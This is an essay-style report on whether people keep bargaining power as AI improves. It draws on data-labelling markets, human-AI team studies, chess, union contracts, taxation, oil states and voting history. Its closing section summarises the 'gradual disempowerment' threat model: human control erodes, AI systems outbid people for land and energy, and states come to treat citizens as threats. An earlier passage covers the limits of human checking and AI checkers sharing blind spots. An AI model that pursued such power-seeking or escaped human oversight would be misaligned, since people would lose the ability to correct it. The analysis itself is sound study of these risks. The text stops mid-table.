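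If all 1,000 advisers could agree to refuse, they could demand at least the $20 million. The economist Daron Acemoglu has proposed union-like organisations that would own data collectively, so that companies could not play workers off against one another. Such an organisation would have to enrol nearly everyone with the relevant knowledge, including people in other countries.

A few specialists are almost impossible to replace, and those who earn $1,000 an hour may well be able to set some of their own terms. But they can still run out of things to teach, unless their field produces new knowledge faster than models absorb it. A surgeon might be able to teach a standard operation only once, but would have something new to teach each year if she developed new operations.

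### Demand that moves to new fields

Individual experts can run out of work while experts as a group still have it, because a developer whose model has learned enough chemistry may start paying for biology or architecture. Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge increases as models become more capable. He expects every job in the economy to need its own AI agents, and every company to need people who can teach those agents how it does things.

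Much of the economy still seems to be left to teach AI. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 tests of AI with an official list of occupations. The tests cover 208 of 923 occupations and 924 of 18,797 tasks (about 5%). Among healthcare practitioners, they cover 12 of 89 occupations. However, the map includes only public tests that models have not yet mastered, so a missing task may be one that AI already does well or one for which a developer has bought training material privately. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that there is plenty left to teach.

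Demand is also spreading to new customers. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and wants to sell to Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with start-ups and large companies in other industries providing the rest. More buyers would help the workers, since the buyers would have to compete for them.

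Training robots has created another large market. Maxinsights, a company in Silicon Valley, pays people to wear cameras while they cook, fold clothes and clean. Its annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $250 million in a year, according to 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights*, an interview published in China in November 2026. Dachwitz notes that Susana Opazo, a data worker in Chile, has written about filming her own housework to train robots. These workers are easy to replace because almost anyone can do these chores.

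When demand shifts to other kinds of expertise, the experts hired earlier often cannot switch. The linguist found openings for doctors, teachers and human resources managers, but he would have needed years to qualify for any of them. A field that needs new experts every few months can grow quickly and still leave most of them without steady work.

The growth of this market supports the claims that people keep a comparative advantage at something and that others will pay for it. The division of the gains is less encouraging for contractors. Mercor kept about 27% of its revenue in 2025 after direct costs, which are mostly payments to contractors. That share rose to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company reportedly expects it to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% by 2030. Contractors could still earn more in total if revenue grows fast enough, but in 2030 they would receive at most 44 cents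 of each dollar clients spend, compared with as much as 73 cents in 2025.

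## Do people still add something when they work with AI?

Most people who use AI at work use it to do their own jobs and are not paid to train it. Many expect to keep those jobs because a person and a machine together might always do better than a machine alone. Researchers can test this by measuring how well the person, the machine and the team each do the same task.

A human-AI team has complementarity if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If it beats only the person, the AI has helped the person, but the AI alone would do better than the team. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment with an example of each. In identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%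 and the two together 69%.

The AI made people more accurate at both tasks. But an employer can use the AI alone, so a person can bargain only over the difference in accuracy between the team and the AI. The team was 17 points more accurate than the AI for birds and 4 points less accurate for hotel reviews. An employer who cared only about accuracy would pay nothing for a person's opinion of a hotel review, even though people do much better at this task with AI than without it.

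### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that can beat them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov then promoted a form of chess in which players could consult a computer during the game, and from 2005, "freestyle" tournaments allowed any kind of help.

ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs from New Hampshire with three computers won the first of these tournaments. Some of the grandmasters they competed against were rated about 1,000 points higher and also had computers. Two versions of Hydra, a chess machine with far more powerful hardware, entered too, but neither reached the final rounds, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. Kasparov later argued that skill in managing several chess programs, or engines, could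 make up for weaker chess, according to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research.

It soon became unclear whether teams still played better than engines alone. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reports that an engine playing on its own came first among 112 entrants in the main stage of the sixth tournament. About half the entrants let an engine play automatically, as did five of the ten who qualified for the final, so teams did no better than engines at qualifying. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used computer analysis to compare moves from the eight tournaments of 2005–2008 with moves from games between engines of the same years. Teams produced 85 of the 100 best performances when the measure was how often they chose the same moves as a stronger, later engine, but slightly fewer than half of the best performances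 when it was the average size of their mistakes.

In 2010 the mathematician Timothy Chow wrote in *AI in Chess/Kasparov* that the amount a human could contribute "keeps shrinking", but it had not disappeared by 2014. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that in a tournament with a $20,000 prize fund, teams of people and engines led engines playing alone by 53.5 points to 42.5 after 96 games. The teams had White, which moves first, in 54 of those games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal numbers of each they would have scored about 54% instead of 56%. Nickel attributes their lead mainly to the opening moves, which people could prepare in advance.

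The best recent evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use engines, so nearly every player is in effect a team. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) describes winning the world championship with only two wins, one of which came from an opponent's clerical error. He used to win by researching positions that engines evaluated incorrectly, but engines built on neural networks had made this very difficult within about two years. Tani (2026) told the sport's federation in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that players in the current world final, which began in December 2024, had finished 54% of the games by August 2026, all of them draws.

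These draws do not prove that people add nothing, because no opponent was an engine playing alone. Perfect play may also lead to a draw, in which case even a useful human contribution could not produce a win. But if some people still improved much on their engines' moves, they should sometimes beat those who did not. The last clear evidence of a human contribution is therefore from 2014, 17 years after Deep Blue's victory. People can evidently remain useful long after a machine surpasses the best of them.

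During those years their contribution moved from choosing a strategy to choosing between engines and preparing openings. Machines may be able to make those choices too. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) paired a strong engine with a program that imitates human players, and found that the team could in principle beat either one playing alone if the right partner was chosen for each position. A neural network with no chess expertise then learned to choose between them better than an expert.

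### Experiments with older and newer AI

In a 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) above people alone, but 0.23 below the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options and teams scored 0.27 below the better partner. On creative tasks such as writing, teams scored 0.19 above the better partner, but there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance. Which partner was stronger made a larger difference than the type of task. Teams scored 0.46 above the better partner when the person was stronger and 0.54 below when the AI was stronger.

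In more than 95% of these systems, the person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. If so, people are least able to correct an AI on the tasks where it outperforms them.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of those experiments used simple classification software. The same three researchers have since examined generative AI, such as chatbots. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), they had AI agents find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, so most research on working with AI cannot show whether the person added anything.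 Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies differed in too many other ways to prove that this was the cause.

Doctors working with AI can do better than doctors alone but still worse than the AI alone. In Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues' *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), kidney specialists and other doctors named up to three possible diagnoses for difficult written cases. They included the right one 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% of the time with suggestions from GPT-5, while GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. When the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, the doctor accepted the correction in only 85 of 178 answers. Doctors rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one, doing so in only one of 69 answers that began right. GPT-5's lead might be smaller in a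 clinic, where patients' symptoms aren't already neatly written up.

Other recent studies did find complementarity. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), Riedl and Weidmann analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone scored 55.5%, GPT-4o alone scored 71%, and people who could converse with GPT-4o scored higher than both. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with advice from a language model outperformed the better of the two working alone by about 10%. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and people may have less to add to its successors.

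Combining people's and machines' separate answers can also help if they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems. But in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), combining the best human forecaster's predictions about new companies with those of the best AI model did not improve on the model's predictions alone.

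Even where people add something, AI can make them easier to replace. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker problem-solvers by about 59%, so an employer who used to need an excellent problem-solver might now manage with an average one. They also found that working well with AI is a skill partly separate from solving problems alone, and that it depends on judging what information the AI has. People with this skill could earn more while it is scarce.

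### Checking and directing AI

One account of a lasting human role is that somebody has to tell AI what to do and make sure that it has done it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking will become the main limit on economic growth. More compute keeps making it cheaper to have AI do a task, but checking the result takes human time, which does not get cheaper. They sort work by these two costs:

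| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | AI does the work and people check it | Companies are tempted to use AI unchecked |
| **Hard to automate** | People do the work | People do the work and rely on unwritten know-how |

Checking AI's work could employ many people. If a check takes half an hour, one person can do 16 in an eight-hour day, so a company whose AI produces 1,600 pieces of work a day needs 100 people to check them all. If the AI's output grows tenfold, the company needs 1,000.

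But the company will pay for a check only if it prevents a large enough loss. Suppose that 5% of the AI's work contains a serious error, a checker catches 80% of these errors, and each one would cost the company $1,000. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $40, so if it takes half an hour, the company can pay a checker at most $80 an hour. If the AI improves and only 1% of its work contains a serious error, that maximum falls to $16 an hour. Pay could still rise if companies gave AI more important work, where a mistake costs millions. And if half of each loss falls on customers or the public, the company will value the check half as much. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect companies to use a lot of unchecked AI work even when checking it would be better for society.

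They also describe two ways in which the supply of human checkers could shrink. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine work themselves, so automating that work leaves fewer experts in the next generation. Today's experts also turn what they know into training data, as the specialists who write rubrics do. The shortage of juniors could strengthen the position of experienced staff for some years, because fewer people could replace them, but the training data would weaken it.

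Software is the best place to look for this bottleneck, because AI now writes most of the code at some companies. At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024 and 75% in 2026, with developers reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) cites figures published by Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, showing that AI was producing 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes by September 2026. But only 11.9% of the changes submitted for approval counted as fully autonomous, meaning a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the rest, people did more to set the direction, correct the AI or rewrite its code.

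That figure counts changes, not hours. A change counts as having a human contribution whether an engineer sent the AI four short messages or spent a week rewriting it. If AI let each engineer direct ten times as many changes, people could still be involved in 88% of them while the laboratory needed only a tenth as many engineers for the same output. The laboratory may instead keep all its engineers and produce more, as airlines did with pilots after the jet engine.

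Other evidence suggests the human steps slow the whole process. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Releases would rise by 30% if, for example, writing code took 36% of the time needed for a release and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before. The remaining steps, such as testing, review and deciding what to build, would then take up 83% of the time. However, downloads did not rise to match, so some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing.

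Engineers who steer AI have more leverage than anyone who labelled images on Mechanical Turk did. If all such engineers at DeepMind stopped work, most code changes would stall, and replacements would need time to learn how its systems fit together. A single engineer has much less leverage, because colleagues can take over the work.

The leverage may not last, because AI is starting to do this work too. Automated tests check code, and language models check other models' answers. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers can share the blind spots of the systems they check, which would be a good reason to keep people involved. But a company can train its AI on the engineers' corrections. DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, says AI's help in building its successors is already a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment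 for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

### New tasks

People could also stay in demand by moving to new tasks. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model the economy as a range of tasks ordered by complexity. Machines take over the simplest tasks first, while new, more complex tasks, in which people have the comparative advantage, replace the oldest ones. If new tasks appear as fast as existing ones are automated, labour's share of income stays the same.

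The model also contains a force that can restore the balance. Automation makes labour cheaper, so inventors have more to gain from creating new uses for it and less to gain from replacing it. But if machines become too cheap compared with people, the economy ends up automating everything.

History gives this account real support. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that occupations with new job titles explain about half of the growth in US employment between 1980 and 2007. What matters for the future is how long a new task stays out of reach of machines. In the long run, the number of tasks people do equals the number of new ones each year multiplied by the years each one lasts. Suppose that an economy has 100 tasks and people do 60 of them:

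| Years before machines take over a new task | New tasks needed each year to keep people at 60 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2 |
| 20 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 1 | 60 |

Most of the human computation tasks that machines have mastered took them between five and 18 years, but the linguist who wrote questions to defeat AI models had almost run out of ideas for them after about a year. If most new tasks stayed beyond machines for only a year, the economy would have to replace more than half of its tasks every year, and people would have to retrain as often. An AI that could already do everything people do might learn a new task before people did.

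This is the most open-ended of the three accounts, because there is no fixed limit on how many people new tasks could employ. The first people to master a new task also have an unusual kind of leverage, since they are scarce and an employer who needs the task done has few alternatives. That leverage weakens as other people learn the task, and weakens further once a machine can do it. To keep bargaining power this way, workers would have to keep moving to the newest tasks, which is easier for a young programmer than for a surgeon with fifteen years of training.

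### Work that customers want a person to do

Some customers want a person even if a machine could do the job equally well. Much of the work that Restrepo calls supplementary may be of this kind. The price of a machine usually caps the wage for work it can do, but not when customers will pay extra for a person. Suppose a machine makes coffee for almost nothing, but customers will pay $3 more to have a person serve it. A barista who serves 30 customers an hour brings in an extra $90 an hour, however cheap the machine becomes. If people with money always spent a tenth of it on such human service, the labour share could not fall much below a tenth.

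Chess is an example of this demand. Engines have been stronger than any human for about two decades, yet the International Chess Federation offered $2.5 million in prize money for the 2024 world championship match between two unaided players. That was 125 times the prize fund of the 2014 freestyle tournament, where the chess was better. Players also still enjoy taking part. Tani reports that entries to the preliminary rounds of the correspondence championship rose by 23% in 2026, even though almost nobody can win a game in the final.

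In a field experiment on sales calls, *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to calls from a chatbot or a human. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as skilled employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by about 80%. The customers strongly preferred people, but the company could easily get around this by not disclosing the chatbot, so the preference protected the sales staff only if disclosure was required.

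Experiments on comfort and religion find something similar. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues report that people found AI-written supportive messages more empathetic when they believed a person had written them. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), Jackson, Yam and colleagues report that worshippers found a robot's sermon less credible than a priest's. These studies measured reactions over minutes or hours, and people who grow up with AI companions may feel differently.

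Few people work in jobs where the preference for a particular person is strongest. The United States has fewer than 25,000 professional athletes, for example. Care work employs far more people, including about four million home health and personal care aides, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but the aides' median pay in 2024 was only about $17 an hour. Their jobs are also weak evidence that people prefer human carers, since no robot on sale can yet bathe and dress a frail person safely. The law protects judges by requiring a human in the role, but lawmakers could remove that requirement.

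Withdrawing this work can hurt. A famous singer can set terms because nobody else can fill in if she cancels a tour. If care workers walk out, people may go unwashed or miss their medicine within a day. But the harm falls mainly on patients and their families, who may have no power over wages, and many carers are unwilling to cause it. A coffee shop customer who insists on a human barista rarely insists on a particular one, so if thousands of people want the job, the owner can keep most of the $90.

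## Why states and employers have needed ordinary people

The last step of the protective argument is that companies, states and AI systems have to take people's interests into account because they depend on people. Dependence has often had this effect. Employers needed workers, who could strike, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. Governments also feared riots, but that is a different kind of leverage, because people can riot without being useful to anyone.

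### Scarce workers and workers who can stop production

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright used the term "structural power" for the power workers get from their place in the economy rather than from organising. In *Forces of Labor* (2003), Beverly Silver divided it into two kinds. Workers have marketplace bargaining power if employers would struggle to replace them. They have workplace bargaining power if a lot of other work stops when they stop working.

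A dermatologist who earns $250 an hour training AI has the first kind but little of the second, because the project can carry on without her. The London dockers of 1889 were the opposite. They did casual, mostly unskilled work, and more men came to the dock gates each morning than the employers could use. But when about 100,000 port workers stopped work together, ships could not unload. After five weeks the employers agreed to raise the basic rate from fivepence to sixpence an hour. The dockers also needed organisation. Pickets kept replacements out, and donations, including about £30,000 from Australia, fed the strikers' families.

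Numbers and skill help people less without such a position. Britain had more than 200,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s, but they worked separately at home, so no group of them could halt the industry. When power looms displaced them, output rose while wages stagnated. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) attributes this to the workers' lack of bargaining power. By contrast, in 1998 about 9,200 strikers at two General Motors parts factories in Flint, Michigan, shut down nearly all of the company's North American assembly plants.

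Coal miners had an even stronger position, because trains, factories and power stations all ran on coal. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that because coal travelled from a few mines along a few railway lines, miners, railwaymen and dockers could cut off a country's energy, and that this helped workers win the vote and the welfare state. Oil needed fewer workers. It flowed through pipelines, and a tanker could change course if a port was on strike.

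The British miners' strikes of 1972 and 1984 show how quickly such a position can weaken. The 1972 strike caused power cuts within weeks, and the miners won a large pay rise after seven weeks. When they struck again in 1984, the government had built up coal stocks at power stations, which could also burn more oil, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The electricity supply held, and the strikers went back after a year without an agreement. Mining took as much skill as before, but the government could now withstand a much longer strike.

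Replacement workers, like stockpiles, can weaken a strike. In 1981 about 13,000 US air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had not joined the strike kept more than half of flights running.

### Recent agreements on automation and AI

Dockworkers still have strong bargaining power. In October 2024 a strike by about 45,000 of them closed the main US ports from Maine to Texas. JPMorgan estimated the cost to the US economy at $3.8 billion to $4.5 billion a day, or $84,000 to $100,000 per striker. A dockworker on the top basic rate of $39 an hour earned $312 in an eight-hour day. The final loss would have been smaller than the estimate implies, because much of the trade was only delayed. Even so, employers settled on pay after three days, and the basic rate will rise by 62% over six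 years.

Film and television workers had to stay on strike much longer. The writers' strike of 2023 lasted 148 days, according to Rutgers, and the actors' strike lasted 118.

| Workers | Main terms on automation or AI | Current agreement ends |
|---|---|---|
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers | No fully automated terminals; job guarantees when employers add semi-automated equipment | September 2030 |
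| Film and television writers | Companies cannot require writers to use AI, or use AI text to reduce their credit or pay | May 2030 |
| Film and television actors | Consent and pay for digital copies of an actor; talks with the union before a synthetic performer replaces one | Mid-2030 |

The writers' union also kept the right to challenge the use of members' scripts to train AI (DLA Piper, 2023). This is weaker than a ban because the union would still have to win the challenge.

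The Hollywood writers' and actors' unions both renewed their agreements in 2026 without a strike. The writers reached a deal after only about three weeks of talks (Fortune, 2026), and their new agreement keeps all the AI protections of 2023 (WGA, *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, 2026). The actors' new contract adds protections against synthetic performers (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026). Only about 19% of eligible members voted, and more than 90% of them approved it. In October, actors also ratified four-year contracts for television animation (Ray, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, 2026).

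The studios evidently still feared strikes. These contracts usually last three years, and the studios asked for a fourth for more stability. The actors' union agreed only after the studios offered something in return, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). But the writers' pay rises were smaller than before. The 2023 agreement raised most minimum rates by 5%, 4% and 3.5%, or 13% in all. The new one raises most of them by 1.5% and then by 3% three times, according to WGA (2026), which comes to about 11% over a longer period. The union may have accepted less because it also wanted money for its health plan.

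These gains depended on human ability to different degrees. Machines could already do much of the dockworkers' job. Rotterdam opened an automated container terminal in 1993, and Long Beach and Los Angeles also have them. Dockworkers still had leverage because employers could not replace them quickly. Building such a terminal takes years, while a strike stops trade the same day. A single union also represented the workers at all the ports, so shippers could not switch to another port along the coast.

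The evidence is less clear for writers and actors. In 2023 no AI could reliably write a good series or play a leading role. Models had improved greatly by 2026, yet the unions kept their protections. Studios may still have found human work better, or judged that the protections cost them little. Studios also have a legal reason to employ writers, because a work without a human author can't be copyrighted in the US.

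Video game performers faced a more direct threat to their leverage, because a studio with a digital copy of an actor's voice could keep producing new lines during a strike. After striking for nearly a year, the performers won an agreement in 2025 that lets them suspend their consent to new material from such copies if they strike again. The clause protects their ability to withhold work that a machine can already do, but it would not help if a wholly synthetic voice were good enough for the studio.

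All three agreements in the table end in 2030, when the unions will have to bargain again. Their position will depend on what machines can do by then.

### Taxes

A ruler can seize a farmer's field more easily than a merchant's money, which the merchant can hide or move abroad. A government that gets much of its income from people who can do this has to offer them something in return for their cooperation. A promise to spend the money well is not enough, because the ruler could break it after collecting the tax. Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, describe democratic institutions as a solution to this problem, because citizens who can punish a ruler have more reason to trust the ruler's promises.

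Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, living on customs duties and revived feudal fees. In 1640 he had to recall it because he could not pay for a war against the Scots. Its members used the opportunity to limit his power to tax without their consent.

However, those members mostly spoke for landowners and merchants. Most American workers began to pay income tax only during the Second World War, long after most men had won the vote. The need for taxes therefore explains the influence of people with property better than it explains the influence of everyone else. Taxation also doesn't always lead to representation. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had produced revolts but little pressure for democracy.

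### Soldiers

A government that needs millions of soldiers has reason to keep them and their families loyal. Before the First World War, about 40% of British men could not vote. In 1918, after conscription had sent many of them to fight, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, with the age lowered to 19 for those who had served in the war. Most women over 30 also gained the vote, and the electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was still drafting young men to fight in Vietnam.

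Military service has also gone unrewarded. More than a million Indians served overseas for Britain in the First World War, but India did not become independent until 1947. Hundreds of thousands of Black Americans served in the same war, and most of those who came home to the South still could not vote. Governments can recruit people by force, or from groups too weak to demand anything in return. A government's need for soldiers gives people leverage only if they can refuse to serve or make their officers fear mutiny.

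### Unrest and the vote

It is harder to explain why an elite would give poor people the vote rather than just offer them money. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that when the threat of revolution is temporary, poor people can't trust the elite's promises of money.

Suppose a successful revolution would be worth $300 a year to each poor person. To prevent one, the elite offers each of them $1,000 a year but will pay only in years when a revolution is possible. If that is one year in ten, the offer is worth $100 a year on average, and the poor do better by rebelling. If it is every other year, the offer is worth $500 a year on average, and they accept it. When the threat is rare, the elite has to give the poor the vote to prevent a revolution, because a poor majority can then set taxes itself, even in years when no revolution is possible.

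Surprisingly, the theory implies that a permanently strong workers' movement may be less likely to win the vote, because it can make rulers keep promises of money. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced a welfare state but became a full democracy only in 1919. Britain and France extended the vote earlier, although their workers were less organised.

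British history fits the theory in other ways. Riots and protests preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the calmer 1850s, the House of Commons resisted several proposals for further reform. Parliament extended the vote again in 1867, after an economic downturn and riots in London's Hyde Park. Working-class voters became the majority in every urban constituency. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927.

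The timing does not rule out other causes. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition between parties and pressure from the middle class contributed, especially to votes for women. They also assume in their model that nobody can take the vote away once it is granted, because they argue that political parties make this difficult. But in France, all men gained the vote after the revolution of 1848, and new restrictions took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850. A coup followed in 1851.

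If the theory is right, people who expect to lose leverage should use it to gain lasting rights while they still have it. Mohseni also gives this advice for bargaining with AI. But the threat in this theory comes from people's ability to do damage, which a lasting comparative advantage at some kind of work would not preserve.

### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their income without much work from their population. Political scientists call them rentier states because that income is rent from natural resources, usually oil. If people have political influence because governments need them economically, rentier states should be less democratic than others.

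Ross tested this with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with the country's oil exports as a share of its economy five years earlier. He allowed for average income, past democracy, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Ross estimated that oil exports of about 45% of the economy, the level in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points.

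Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. Farming employs many more people for the same value of exports and usually brings less money directly to the government. This difference is some of the best evidence that it matters whether a country's income depends on its people's work, although the comparison cannot separate the effect of employment from the effect of government revenue.

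Ross also tried to explain the link between oil and democracy. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. But the link between taxes and democracy disappeared within two or three years. Government spending and the size of the state also seemed to matter, and oil exporters spent more on their armed forces.

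The findings rely heavily on comparisons between countries, which may differ in other ways. When Ross compared each country only with its own past, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this kind of comparison with data going back to 1800 and concluded that oil and minerals did not make countries less democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using the same data. They found no strong evidence of an effect before the late 1970s but a large one afterwards. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democracies more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross argue that oil could help rulers stay in power only once they received the money from it, and that foreign companies had kept most of the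 profits until the 1970s, when governments took over their assets or forced them to accept new contracts.

Wiens and colleagues found that, across 166 countries between 1816 and 2006, more dependence on natural resources made dictatorships less likely to become democracies but had no appreciable effect on whether existing democracies survived. When Bergougui and Murshed (2020) did not account for earlier democratic institutions, they similarly found evidence that oil harmed democracy in 100 developing countries. Swenson and Schmoll write in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana, which recently became a major oil producer, has not seen the political transformation that the theory predicts.

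Researchers still disagree about how oil affects politics. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, thinks there is robust evidence that oil helps dictatorships last. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, think the field may be further from a consensus than it was a decade earlier.

### Norway and Qatar

Norway adopted a constitution in 1814 and gave the vote to all men in 1898 and to women in 1913, so voters already controlled the government when companies found large amounts of oil in 1969. The country put much of the oil money into a public fund and remained a democracy. Wiens and colleagues give Canada, Britain and the United States as similar examples.

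But Norway still needed its people. Oil, gas and coal exports were about 13% of its economy in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait, and most Norwegian adults worked and paid substantial taxes. Its history shows that strong institutions can survive a large new source of income, but it doesn't show that they could survive if almost nobody's work mattered.

Qatar's citizens, whose comfortable lives Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil compared to humanity's future, are closer to that condition, but they have little political power. In 2021, Qatar held its first election for its legislative council, for two thirds of the seats. Three years later, citizens voted in a referendum to abolish these elections, with about 90% in favour according to the official result. The emir now appoints the whole council. The citizens kept their benefits, but they have few ways to defend them if a future emir decides to spend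 the money on something else.

### From oil money to AI money

Irwin and colleagues compare rentier states with future governments that raise most of their money by taxing AI, and warn that such governments would have less reason to look after their citizens. The comparison works best for a government that collects the money directly from a few companies or data centres. If AI companies keep most of the profits, as foreign oil companies did before the 1970s, the government would depend on those companies instead.

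It also matters who buys the AI. Oil states sell mostly to foreigners. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing final customers' use of AI, for example at 10 cents per dollar spent. A government that relied on this tax would still need its people to have money to spend. But if that money came from the government, they could not put much pressure on it by threatening to stop spending.

Oil states have still needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom can disobey orders, so past experience may understate the danger if AI could do those jobs too. But the evidence that oil harms democracy comes mainly from countries that were not yet democracies, while many of the leading AI companies are in countries that already are. The reassuring finding about democracies rests on few relevant cases, since Wiens and colleagues counted only 72 changes from democracy to dictatorship in almost two centuries,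 and few democracies have depended on natural resources as heavily as Kuwait does.

### Rights won by people with little leverage

Children, pensioners and many disabled people could not halt an economy by refusing to work, yet they have won important rights. This suggests that moral arguments can succeed without economic leverage.

One reply is that people with more leverage often secured these rights, partly for their own benefit. Britain's Factory Act of 1847 limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours of work a day. Adult men campaigned for it too. The mills could not easily run without the women and teenagers, so the men expected to go home earlier as well. Workers also have their own reasons to support pensions, since they hope to grow old themselves and many would otherwise have to support their parents.

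That reply does not explain everything. In 1977 about 150 disabled people and their supporters occupied a federal office in San Francisco for more than three weeks, until the US government signed rules against discrimination by organisations that received federal money. The protest put pressure on the government, but the protesters also had powerful allies. The machinists' union helped a delegation travel around Washington, and the Black Panther Party brought food to those in the office.

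Pensioners have another source of power in their votes, which count as much as anyone else's. In many countries they also vote more often than young people do. The vote can therefore protect people whose work nobody needs, at least while governments respect elections. But pensioners have always lived alongside millions of workers, taxpayers and soldiers who had their own reasons to defend those elections.

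Animals cannot vote or go on strike, so their protection depends entirely on human goodwill. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and many countries now have much broader ones. These laws have prevented a lot of suffering, but people still decide how farm animals live and kill billions of them each year for food.

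## Gradual disempowerment: the argument, the objections and the replies

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if every AI did what its users wanted. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation.
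2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in all three.
3. Competition will push companies, governments and individuals to use it, including those who would rather not.
4. A loss of influence in one area will make losses in the others more likely.
5. Eventually people will no longer have the means to reverse the change.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without any AI seeking power. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they also influence them without trying. A café sells coffee that ordinary people like because those people have money to spend, and most of them have it because somebody needs their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. If wages shrank and nothing replaced them, people would lose influence as customers as well as workers.

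| | Why it needs people now | Milder outcome | Extreme outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | They do the work and buy the products | People live well but have little say in what the economy produces | AI systems outbid people for land and energy |
| State | They pay taxes, run offices and serve as soldiers | Elections continue, but AI shapes and carries out most policy | The state treats its citizens as a nuisance or a threat |
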